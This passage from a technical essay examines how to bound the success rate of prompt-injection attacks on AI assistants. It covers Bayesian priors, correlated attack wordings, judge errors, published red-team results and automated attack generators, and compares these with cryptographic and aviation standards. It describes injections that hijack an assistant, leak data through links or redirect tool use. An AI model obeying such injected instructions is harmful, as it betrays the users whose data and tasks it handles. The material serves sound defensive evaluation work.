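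Prior knowledge can also concern the attacks themselves. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine random test results with prior assumptions and with information about how often each input occurs. The estimate can then be adjusted if the mix of inputs changes. For example, the attackers of the invented assistant from the opening section send 90% plain commands, 9.9% forged notices and 0.1% tailored texts. A test of 1,000 attacks with no successes would include about 900, 99 and 1 of these, respectively. A separate uniform prior for each kind gives mean success probabilities of 1/902, 1/101 and 1/3, and a weighted average of 0.23%. If tailored texts rise to 10% of the mix and plain commands fall to 80%, the estimate becomes 3.5% without any new trial. The higher estimate is sensible because the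 team has tested only one tailored text. However, the estimate also depends on the choice of categories, since a single uniform prior for all attacks gave 0.10% rather than 0.23%.

### A prior belief that the attack is impossible

Suppose that, while an assistant reads incoming mail, the program around it disables every tool that could send data out. The tester gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that this design makes a data leak impossible, so that p is exactly 0. The other 0.5 is spread uniformly from 0 to 1. If p = 0, a clean run is certain. Under the uniform half of the prior, its probability is the average of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). Bayes' rule gives

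P(p = 0 | n clean trials) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After 1,000 clean trials, the probability that the design is sound is 1,001/1,002, or 0.999. The mean of p is the 1/1,002 chance that the design is flawed times the mean of 1/1,002 if it is, which is about one in a million. With the uniform prior alone, the same trials gave a mean of about one in a thousand. Adding the design argument lowers the estimate by a factor of about a thousand. Reaching the same estimate with the uniform prior alone would take about a million clean trials.

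The result also depends on the uniform half of the prior, which assumes that a flawed design lets through half of all attacks on average. The test can easily rule out most such designs. If a flawed design instead let through one attack in 10,000, it would pass the test with probability 0.905, and the clean run would raise the probability of impossibility only from 0.5 to 0.525. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the apparent caution of a uniform remainder "deceptive". Because it is so pessimistic before the test, a few clean trials raise confidence a lot.

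The invented assistant would probably pass a test of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks. A tester who used the half-and-half prior would then be 99.9% sure that attacks on it are impossible, even though a tailored text succeeds 30% of the time when the assistant is booking a meeting.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere have developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can defend a few prior beliefs but not a whole prior distribution. The assessor states those beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst answer any of these priors gives.

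Suppose the only stated belief is a probability of 0.5 that p = 0, and the assessor wants to know whether the next 1,000 trials will be clean after 1,000 clean ones. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts the whole remaining half on a single value q. If q were large, the first 1,000 trials would probably have exposed it. If q were tiny, the next 1,000 would probably be clean anyway. The worst value lies in between. With x = (1 − q)^1000, the probability that the next 1,000 trials are clean is

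(1 + x²)/(1 + x),

which is lowest at x = √2 − 1, or q ≈ 0.00088. The result is 83%. With the uniform remainder it was 99.95%, so the chance of at least one successful attack has risen from 0.05% to 17% with the same test and the same belief in the design.

Zhao and colleagues start from a different belief, namely that p is probably below some engineering target. They apply it to deaths per mile in self-driving cars, but the calculation works equally well for attacks. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident beforehand that p is at most one in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below one in 1,000. The worst prior puts 0.9 exactly at the target and 0.1 just above the required limit. The number of clean trials then depends heavily on the initial confidence:

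| Confidence before the test that p ≤ 1/10,000 | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that p < 1/1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 830 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 10% | about 5,710 |

The frequentist bound requires about 3,000 clean trials. Strong prior confidence therefore reduces the testing needed, even under the worst prior, while weak confidence increases it. But no number of clean trials can support a limit below one in 10,000, because the assessor has stated no belief about smaller values.

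The method can also measure how much a conclusion depends on the shape of a prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the claim that there is a 99% chance that the next 46 trials are clean. Under the uniform prior, this claim requires 4,602 clean trials. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, and assume the least favourable distribution within each range. The requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 trials, depending on the ranges' boundaries. Assuming a uniform distribution within the ranges therefore reduces the number of trials required by about nine tenths.

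The worst prior depends on the question, so an assessor must search for it again for each one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who assigns probability 0.5 to p = 0 and another 0.4 to values above zero and up to 0.0005. They look for the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the highest average p after the test. Under that prior, 1,000 clean trials raise the probability that p = 0 to 0.67. The worst prior for the probability that p = 0 places the 0.4 just above zero, and under it the same trials raise that probability only to 0.52.

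Strigini and Povyakalo concede that such deliberate pessimism can make a prediction useless. The stated prior beliefs still need evidence, and they strongly influence the result. The basic method also assumes independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

A single successful attack rules out p = 0. If the assessor has stated no belief about the other values, p could then be close to 1 in the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because people normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product after its first failure.

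Bayesian methods offer another way to plan the retest after a fix. Littlewood and Wright carry the old record forward and assume that the fix did not change p. If the first test, planned for 4,602 trials, fails at trial 1,000, the retest needs 5,635 clean trials. If it fails at the last trial, the retest needs only 2,033. An early failure therefore makes the retest longer than starting again from zero would, and a late one makes it shorter. The shorter retest is reasonable only if the fix has not made anything worse, and their calculation leaves out the possibility that it has.

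### When a belief in impossibility is warranted

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two situations in which more than 90% confidence that software is perfect may be plausible. In one, the program does something very simple in a few lines of code that people have checked thoroughly. In the other, the claim covers only a specific kind of failure, which a formal proof rules out.

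A mechanism that removes the attacker's channel can come close to this. If ordinary code disables the sending tools whenever the assistant reads outside text, an engineer can inspect that code without predicting what the language model will do. If the design works, p is zero for every attack text, and therefore for every mix of attacks D and for an attacker with any budget B who cannot get around the mechanism. A clean random sample alone cannot support such a broad conclusion.

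The claim covers only the failure that the mechanism prevents. A hidden instruction could still put the rye bread in the summary. It could also make the assistant write a link containing private data, which leaks when the user clicks it. Researchers also disagree about how much such designs can protect an assistant while keeping it useful.

Even for the specific failure, the argument may be wrong. Bertolino and Strigini note that a mathematical proof applies to an abstract description of a program, and the running system may differ from it. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system was delivered with a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and one realistic test could have revealed it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an expensive safety assessment can fail.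 Testing is therefore useful even when the design argument is strong, particularly for finding gross errors.

A model's trained tendency to ignore injected instructions does not obviously justify the same prior. Training makes some outputs less likely, but nobody can yet inspect a large model and show that it will never follow an injected instruction. The repeated sampling of Llama-3.1-8B showed that an output that is rare in a single answer can still appear over many. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction for self-driving cars, where conventional methods can verify simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning, but methods for proving the learned parts correct are lacking.

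A developer could still defend a weaker belief about a trained model, such as 90% confidence that p is below one in 10,000 for a stated mix of attacks. Good evidence would be a series of earlier models that were trained the same way and met this target over long use. But the new model may differ from them, and attackers may have changed their methods since.

It is also unclear who could supply reliable numbers for the prior. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, people judge probabilities well mainly when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see comparatively few products and rarely learn a reliable product's true failure rate. Whoever states the prior should do so before seeing the test results. Otherwise the clean trials may have influenced it, and applying Bayes' rule would count them twice.

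## Repeated attempts, similar attacks and mistaken judges

The bound of 3/n assumes that all n trials are independent and have the same probability of success, and that the judge records every outcome correctly. Few red-team tests meet these conditions, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, many attacks are rewordings of each other, and judges make mistakes. Differences between scenarios affect the bound less than one might expect. Similar attacks can make the bound several times too low, and a judge that misses successes lowers it further.

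### Easy and hard scenarios

If p were the same in every scenario, the success rate for one attempt would determine the rate for k attempts through the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. Published figures fall well short of this prediction. Gray Swan, a security firm, tests models with attacks that expert red teamers wrote in its online arena, and according to Anthropic it selects attacks that have worked against several models. Anthropic charted the results when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, wrote out the numbers. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38.2% for ten attempts and 99.2% for a hundred. (The chart probably covers Gray Swan's combined set, which includes jailbreaks and other direct attacks as well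 as injections in outside content.)

The shortfall is what we would expect if scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker who has failed ten times is more likely to be in a hard scenario, so the eleventh attempt has a lower chance than the first. To put numbers on this, suppose that p varies between scenarios according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The probability of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over scenarios, is then

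1 − [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)].

Each factor is the probability that the next attempt fails after all earlier ones have failed. For a = 1, nearly all the terms cancel, and the k-attempt success rate is k/(b + k). The one-attempt rate determines b. For Opus 4.5, 1/(b + 1) = 0.047 gives b = 20.3, and if all earlier attempts failed, the chance of success falls from 4.7% on the first attempt to 3.2% on the 11th and 0.8% on the 101st.

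The table compares both predictions with the measured rates, all in percentages, for the five models in the chart. With equal p, the prediction for a hundred attempts is above 99% for every model.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10, equal p | 10, beta | 100 attempts, measured | 100, beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 60.7 | 73.7 | 58.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 59.0 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
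| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3 | 51.1 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 | 41.9 | 53.1 | 44.1 | 72.4 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 33.0 | 63.0 | 83.1 |

At ten attempts, the beta prediction is within four percentage points for every model, although it uses only the one-attempt rate. At a hundred attempts, it is still accurate for Gemini 3 Pro but 20 points too high for Opus 4.5. Changing the parameter a does not help much, because a beta distribution that matches Opus 4.5 at one and a hundred attempts predicts a success rate of 27.5% at ten.

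A cruder mixture fits Opus 4.5 better. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. The fit is weak evidence that there are exactly two groups, because the mixture has two adjustable numbers and there are only three measurements. It also cannot show that the other 37% are safe. If p were 1 in 10,000 in each of those scenarios, 100 attempts would succeed in only about 1% of them, and the chart would look almost the same.

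Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The success rate was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. If every attempt had the same success probability p, the rate with 15 attempts would be 3.0%. Rounding could explain most of this gap, because a true one-attempt rate of 0.15% would give a prediction of 2.2%. A single weak scenario would also explain it. If attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27, the averages would be 0.2% and 2.1%. On the same benchmark, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% with 15, against a prediction of 37.6%. That gap is far too large to be explained by rounding.

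Counts of broken scenarios are better evidence than a pair of rounded averages. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. If those successes had been spread randomly across the scenarios, they would have occurred in about 27 of them, but they occurred in 13. Against the older Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, but 17 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200. If every attempt had a 7% chance of success, the chance of a given scenario withstanding 200 attempts would be less than one in a million.

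A low k-attempt rate can therefore hide a serious weakness. Two assistants can each fall to 1% of single attempts, one with p = 1% in every scenario and the other with p = 10% in a tenth of its scenarios and zero in the rest. After a hundred attempts, the average success rates are 63% and 10%, so the second assistant looks much safer. But an attacker who knows which scenarios are weak has a 65% chance of breaking it within ten attempts.

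Suppose a team makes 20 attempts in each of 50 scenarios and all 1,000 fail. The probability of this result is the product of 1,000 failure probabilities, which for a given average is largest when they are all equal. This variation therefore cannot make a clean result more likely than it would be with equal p, and the bound of 0.3% still holds for the average over these 50 scenarios. It does not hold for each scenario separately, and the team cannot use it to draw conclusions about a fifty-first scenario unless the 50 can be treated as a sample from some larger set.

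### Similar attacks

A team that treats its scenarios or attacks as a sample has to consider how independent they are. If 20 of the attacks are the same trick in different words, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the last 19 will add less information than the first.

Suppose n trials fall into clusters of m, such as m wordings of one technique. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same cluster. At r = 0 they are unrelated, and at r = 1 they always agree. Trials in different clusters are independent. Each outcome is 1 or 0 and has variance v = p(1 − p). The number of successes in one cluster has a variance made up of m single variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size rv, so it equals

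mv × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Adding the n/m clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the attack success rate, v × [1 + (m − 1)r]/n. A test with n′ independent trials would have variance v/n′. The two are equal when

n′ = n/(1 + (m − 1)r),

which is the effective number of trials, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. The table applies this to clean tests with r = 0.3.

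| Techniques | Wordings of each | Attempts | Effective number | Bound 3/n′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 6.0% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 165 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

With 50 techniques, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 hardly changes the bound. The effective number of attempts can't exceed the number of techniques divided by r, here 167, however many wordings the team tries. Spreading the original 1,000 attempts over 200 techniques tightens the bound far more than making 10,000 attempts with the same 50.

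The formula comes from the variance of a rate, but a standard inequality shows that it also applies to a test with no successes when p is small. If X is the number of successes in a cluster, then P(X ≥ 1) is at least (E[X])²/E[X²], which for small p is about mp/(1 + (m − 1)r). Each cluster is therefore at least as likely to produce a success as its effective number of independent trials, so 3/n′ is a conservative bound. In the test with 50 techniques and 20 wordings, the formula gives 2.0%. The exact bound is 1.8% if a few techniques work about 30% of the time and the others never do, and 1.0% if p follows a beta distribution across techniques.

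A test with no successful attacks provides no estimate of r, since every outcome is the same, so the tester has to use a value from a system that did fail. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, an attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, or about 48 of 1,290, all of them in 11 environments. Fitting a beta distribution, for which r equals 1/(a + b + 1), to these totals gives r of about 0.6. If the 11 environments were all equally weak and the others immune, r would be about 0.4.

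With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23%. With a correlation r between 0.4 and 0.6, the effective number of independent attempts is about 200 to 280, and the bound for browser environments of this kind rises to between 1.1% and 1.5%. The safeguards may have changed the correlation, which would make the borrowed value of r wrong, but r = 0 is surely a worse guess. For the earlier Opus 4.5 browser test, Anthropic reported about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result, which is only a few dozen environments at 100 attempts each. If r were also 0.6 in that test, 3,000 attempts in 30 environments would count as only about 50 independent ones.

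### Public benchmarks and automated red teams

AgentDojo, the public benchmark that the earlier banking tasks came from, has 949 test pairs, each combining one of 97 user tasks with an attacker's goal. Tasks in the same domain, such as banking or travel, share their goals, so the 949 pairs use only a few dozen goals. If there are 35 goals, each appears in about 27 pairs, and a modest r of 0.2 lowers the effective number of pairs to 153. The true figure is probably lower, because pairs also share user tasks and the formula leaves that out.

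The attack template matters even more, because all the attempts in a test that puts the same wording around every goal belong to a single template cluster. Chen and colleagues also ran their six stock templates over all 949 pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The least effective template succeeded in 0.53% of pairs and the most effective in 23.60%. A team that used only the least effective one would have seen five successes and computed an upper bound of 1.1%. That bound is correct for that template, but it is less than one-twentieth of the most effective template's success rate on the same pairs.

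If we treat the six templates as a sample of the stock templates an attacker might use, the spread of their success rates implies a correlation of about 0.14 between two pairs with the same template. The 949 pairs then carry as much information about templates in general as seven independent trials. Six templates are too few to estimate the correlation well, and they are not a random sample. Still, adding templates would improve the benchmark, while adding more pairs would do almost nothing.

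*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that automated attackers solve this problem, even though they produce new texts by the thousand. The researchers studied two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both train a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an injection it writes succeeds. The researchers ran each tool against two small open models on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, and kept every injection that worked.

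Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith collected 7,132 successful injections and broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once. RL-Hammer collected 4,282 and broke 33.39%. PISmith averaged about 19 successful injections per broken pair and RL-Hammer about 23, so both repeated goals heavily. To see whether the injections also repeated techniques, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each one redirected its target. They then used a statistical method to reduce the descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques.

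They rebuilt this list at regular intervals during the attack, using all successes up to that point, and scored from 0 to 1 how well it explained a separate set of attacks that neither tool had produced. If a tool kept finding new techniques, its score should have risen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising, or fell, after the first two intervals. The team also built a third tool that earned an extra reward for unfamiliar techniques, and its score eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

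This is good evidence that the collections grew much faster than their variety, but it is not a count of techniques. A language model assigns the scores, which measure coverage of one particular set of outside attacks. Both older tools already encouraged variety, but they did so by comparing wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy this kind of check with superficial changes to the text.

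He and colleagues also retrained the target models on each collection and attacked them again with three methods not used in the training. Under the most successful method, the Qwen3-4B model trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 19 of 40 test pairs (47.5%), and the one trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 11 (27.5%). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the team had chosen these 40 pairs because simple attacks already broke them on the unprotected model. If we treat the two results as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Training on the larger collection also led to more failures in two of the other three comparisons, but the gap in all three was only one or two pairs. The retraining results therefore suggest but don't establish that a larger collection can teach a model less.

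Suppose a red team uses such a tool to try 7,000 injections on a new assistant and none works. If the texts come from 20 techniques and r is 0.3, the effective number of attempts is 66. The bound is then 4.5%, about a hundred times the 0.043% given by 3/7,000. The team can reduce the problem by removing near-copies before the test, as Anthropic reports was done for the 1,130 attacks in Gray Swan's newer benchmark. If it cannot estimate r, it can count each technique as one trial, which assumes r = 1.

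### Judges that miss successes

So far the judge has always been right. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it records as successes, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of real failures that it records as successes. Then

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

If a test of n trials has no recorded successes, the judge raised no false alarms either, so only missed successes matter. The probability of recording nothing is at most (1 − sp)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives sp ≈ 3/n, and the bound becomes

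p ≤ 3/(ns).

After 1,000 trials with no recorded success, the bound is 0.3% with a perfect judge, 0.375% with a sensitivity of 80% and 0.6% with a sensitivity of 50%. A mediocre judge raises the bound much less than testing near-copies does, but the two effects combine. For the 1,000 attempts with 50 techniques and 20 wordings each, a sensitivity of 80% raises the bound from 2.0% to about 2.5%. The 2.5% is slightly too cautious, because random misses also weaken the correlation between recorded outcomes.

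The tester has to measure the judge's sensitivity, s, on attacks known to have succeeded. If the judge recognises all 50 known successes, the 95% lower confidence limit on s is 94%. To keep 95% confidence in the final bound, the tester can split the 5% chance of error equally between the estimate of s and the attack trials. The lower limit on s is then 92.9%, and the upper bound on the attack success probability after 1,000 clean trials is 3.69/(1,000 × 0.929), or 0.40%.

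A system that rarely fails supplies few known successes for measuring a judge's sensitivity, so the examples usually have to come from weaker systems. Their failures may be more obvious than those of a strong system, which would make the measured sensitivity too high for the new test. Average sensitivity also doesn't show which successes the judge misses. A judge with s = 0.9 might miss one success in ten at random, or it might recognise every success of nine techniques and none of the tenth. In the second case, a test with no detected successes gives no bound on the tenth technique's success probability.

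Strict programs can miss a whole class of successful attacks. If success means that the model obeyed the attacker at all, the program that Kurakin and colleagues used misses every hijacking in which the model got an argument wrong.

### Judges that see successes where there are none

False positives do not affect a result with no recorded successes, but when there are a few, most of them can be false positives. Suppose p is one in 10,000, the judge catches every real success, and f is 0.1%. In 100,000 trials there are about ten real successes and 100 false ones. The observed rate is then about 0.11%, eleven times the true value, and ten out of eleven recorded successes are mistakes. Even a judge that labels 99.9% of failures correctly is too inaccurate to measure a probability this small on its own.

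Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).

With f = 0.1% and s = 1, the correction turns an observed rate of 0.11% into the true rate, p = 0.01%. But if f were 0.11%, the same observation would mean p = 0, and if f were 0.09%, p would be 0.02%. The correction works only if the tester knows f to within a small fraction of p, and measuring f is itself a rare-event problem. By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.001% takes 300,000 known failures with no false alarms.

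Anthropic used another Claude model as the judge in its browser test of Opus 4.5. It said the judge had near-perfect recall (sensitivity) but could produce false positives, and rightly called the resulting estimate of robustness conservative. But the reported 1.4% success rate combines real successes with an unknown number of false positives. If the false-positive rate f had been 0.5%, the true success rate would have been about 0.9%. For the later browser test of Opus 5, Anthropic used a program inside each environment to check whether the injection had worked.

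Small differences between systems are especially unreliable. In the Opus 5 computer-use test without extended thinking, turning on a safeguard appeared to raise the attack success rate from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic notes that this was one additional success in 2,800 attempts and dismisses it as noise. A single mistaken verdict by the judge could also have produced the increase.

### Checking the verdicts

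The easiest way to remove false positives is to have a person review every recorded success. If p is one in 10,000 and f is 0.1%, a test of 10,000 trials produces about eleven recorded successes, which a person can read in an afternoon. If the reviewer is reliable, this removes nearly all the false positives. It doesn't change s, because the reviewer never sees the successes that the judge missed.

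Finding missed successes by randomly checking recorded failures is slow. If a person reads 1,000 recorded failures and finds no missed success, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of recorded failures that are really successes. They could have got the same bound by judging 1,000 trials without the automatic judge. It is usually more useful to test the judge on known successes, or to read the outputs that came closest to a success, such as those in which the model mentioned the injected instruction or began to act on it.

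A second judge can also help. Suppose two judges each have s = 80% and f = 0.1%, and make their errors independently. If the team records a success when either judge reports one, sensitivity rises to 96% and the false-positive rate doubles to 0.2%. If the team requires both judges to agree, the false-positive rate falls to one in a million, but sensitivity falls to 64%. A team that expects almost no successes should use the first rule and have a person review every flagged output, since 10,000 trials would produce only about 20 false positives.

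The gain from using two judges depends on their making different mistakes. If each misses 20% of successes and three quarters of those misses are the same cases, the pair catches 85% of successes, compared with 96% if their misses were independent. Two language models with similar training and the same instructions may well miss mostly the same cases. A program that checks which tools the assistant called and a model that reads the conversation are more likely to make different mistakes, because the program can detect an action that the conversation does not mention, and the model can recognise a hijacking that the program's rule does not cover.

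## Negligible probability in cryptography and the number of trials it would take to show it

Even with independent trials and an error-free judge, 1,000 attacks without a success only put an upper bound of 0.3% on p. Cryptographers routinely work with probabilities such as 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39, which no feasible amount of testing could establish.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security through a game between a challenger, who runs the scheme, and an adversary, who attacks it. For an encryption scheme, the adversary submits two messages of equal length. The challenger picks one at random, encrypts it with a secret key and returns the result, and the adversary guesses which message it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure how far the adversary's probability of winning is from one half. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and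 Shoup, 2017) calls this difference the adversary's bit-guessing advantage. An adversary who wins 50.1% of games has an advantage of 0.001.

The definition has to limit the adversary's computing power, because an unlimited adversary could try every key. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as a possible upper limit for a patient and well-funded attacker.

The baseline, or target probability, depends on the game. Shoup (2004) describes security in general as the requirement that, for every efficient adversary, the probability of some event stays very close to the target, which is typically 0 or 1/2. The target is 0 when the adversary tries to forge a digital signature. It would also be 0 if the adversary wrote text for an assistant's inbox and won if the assistant obeyed it, so the best possible advantage would be r(B, s), the success probability of the strongest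 attacker with budget B.

### What "negligible" means

Most schemes have a security parameter λ, such as the length of the key. Boneh and Shoup compare it to a dial that trades speed for security. Each setting of the dial gives a different scheme, so the adversary's advantage is a function f(λ). This function is negligible if, for every c > 0, there is a λ₀ such that for all λ ≥ λ₀

|f(λ)| < 1/λ^c.

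In other words, f eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial and stays there.

The function 2^-λ passes this test. Multiplying it by λ^c gives 2^(c log₂ λ − λ), which tends to zero because λ grows faster than any constant multiple of log₂ λ. For c = 10, 2^-λ is below 1/λ^10 for all λ ≥ 59.

The function λ^-10 is not negligible, because it is larger than 1/λ^11, the bound for c = 11, at every λ above 1. The constant 10^-9 is not negligible either, because 1/λ, the bound for c = 1, is smaller than 10^-9 once λ exceeds 10^9.

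The definition uses polynomials because an efficient attacker can repeat an attack. Mike Rosulek's textbook chapter *What Qualifies as "Negligible" Success Probability?* (LibreTexts) gives the example of an attacker who guesses a λ-bit key λ^42 times. The chance of success is λ^42/2^λ, which still tends to zero as λ grows. If each attempt worked with probability λ^-10, an attacker could make λ^10 independent attempts and succeed about 63% of the time.

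A single number cannot be negligible in this sense. For example, 2^-30, or about one in a billion, is the value of the negligible function 2^-λ at λ = 30 and of the non-negligible function λ^-10 at λ = 8. Someone who knows only that an attack succeeds with probability 2^-30 cannot tell which function it came from. A deployed assistant has one fixed p for a given attack and scenario, so the term does not apply to p, however small it is.

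To call an attacker's chance of success negligible in this sense, a developer would have to choose an adjustable quantity to serve as λ, such as the amount of training against injections, and show that every efficient attacker's chance falls faster than any inverse polynomial as λ increases. Measurements at a few settings could not show this, since the definition only concerns what happens as λ grows without limit.

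### Concrete targets and the cost of sampling them

People use a cipher at one fixed setting of λ, so cryptographers also need a claim for that setting. A concrete security claim states that no adversary who runs for time t and makes q queries to the scheme has an advantage above ε, a bound that would mean little without the time limit. Packt's *Computational security* gives the example of a scheme that nobody can break with a probability above 10^-40 in 300 years on the fastest available supercomputer.

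Designers often set one target for attacks that improve with computing power and another for failures that do not. *Defining Multi-Party Computation*, a chapter on protocols that let people compute jointly on private data, therefore uses separate symbols for the computational and statistical security parameters.

The usual target for computational security is 128 bits. Brandão's *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* gives this as an example of a required strength for submissions to NIST, the US standards institute. With a 128-bit key, one guess succeeds with probability 2^-128. The target probability is this small because an attacker who has intercepted a message can test guesses privately and very fast. If each of Boneh and Shoup's 10,000 computers tried a billion keys a second for ten years, the chance of finding the key would be about one in 10^17.

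The usual statistical target is 2^-40. It applies, for example, to the chance that a cheating participant escapes a random check. More computing power does not increase that chance, and each attempt requires an honest participant who may notice the cheating. LibreTexts compares 2^-40 to being dealt a royal flush in two consecutive games of poker.

Showing with 95% confidence that an attack's success probability is at most p takes about 3/p trials with no successful attacks (the rule of three). The table is calculated for a team that runs 1,000 trials a second at a cost of one cent each.

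| Bound on p | Clean trials | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | $300 | 30 seconds |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | $30,000 | 50 minutes |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | $30 million | 35 days |
| 2^-40 | 3.3 × 10^12 | $33 billion | 105 years |
| 2^-64 | 5.5 × 10^19 | $5.5 × 10^17 | 1.75 billion years |
| 2^-128 | 1.0 × 10^39 | $10^37 | 3 × 10^28 years |

LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a Computationally Infeasible Attack* puts all human economic activity since 300,000 BC at about $2 quadrillion. A test for a probability of 2^-64 would cost almost 280 times as much.

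The figures for 2^-40 are less extreme. If trials became a thousand times cheaper and the team ran a million of them a second, the test would cost $33 million and take 38 days. But the trials have to be independent, and if attacks that use the same technique had a correlation of 0.3, the team would need about a trillion different techniques. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate, because even a false-positive rate of one in a billion would produce about 3,300 false alarms for people to check.

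A test of this size with no successes would still bound only q(D). If a text that works 30% of the time made up one in 10^13 of the attacks in D, the team would probably never draw it, but an attacker could still find and use it.

Sampling is even less practical for games with a target of 1/2. After n games, the standard error of the adversary's win rate is about 1/(2√n), so reducing it to 2^-40 takes 2^78 games, or about 3 × 10^23. Bounding the probability of an event with target 0 at 2^-40 takes about 100 billion times fewer trials.

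### How cryptographers arrive at these figures

For most of the history of cryptography, according to Abdalla, in *Brief Introduction to Provable Security*, designers and attackers tried to outsmart each other with ad hoc methods. Modern designers often give a proof instead. They start by supposing that some adversary wins the security game with advantage ε in time t. They then show how to turn that adversary into a program that solves a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers, with a related probability and running time. If no program can solve the problem that well, no such adversary exists. The proof covers every adversary within the limits, including those who use methods nobody has thought of. (Designers do sample some events, such as the decoding failures of the encryption schemes BIKE and HQC, but they then have to extrapolate.)

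The proof depends on the assumption that the problem is hard. For widely used ciphers such as AES-128, the security level is itself an assumption. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) describes the 2^128 level for AES-128 as a common conjecture, which extensive attempts to break the cipher appear to support.

Cryptography therefore also relies on a record of failed attacks. Treated as a sample, this record would support only a modest bound. If 10,000 independent attempts on a cipher had all failed, the bound on the next attempt's chance of success would be 0.03%. The figure of 2^-128 holds only if the assumption is true. Someone who thinks the cipher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having an undiscovered practical weakness should put the overall risk of a break at about the same figure.

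Cryptanalysts' failures are still better evidence than an equal number of failed injections drawn from a list, because cryptanalysts study a short public specification and look for structure they can exploit. They also attack weakened versions of a cipher, which shows how much margin the full version has. A red team can search just as hard for an injection, but a failed search does not support any precise assumption from which someone could derive a tiny p. Nobody has reduced "this model will ignore injected instructions" to a simple mathematical problem that experts have spent decades trying to solve.

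### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation engineers have a similar difficulty with a much less extreme target. In the US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), a "catastrophic" failure condition is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The average probability of each such condition must be on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators arrived at this number because they wanted fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, and divided this allowance among about 100 possible failure conditions.

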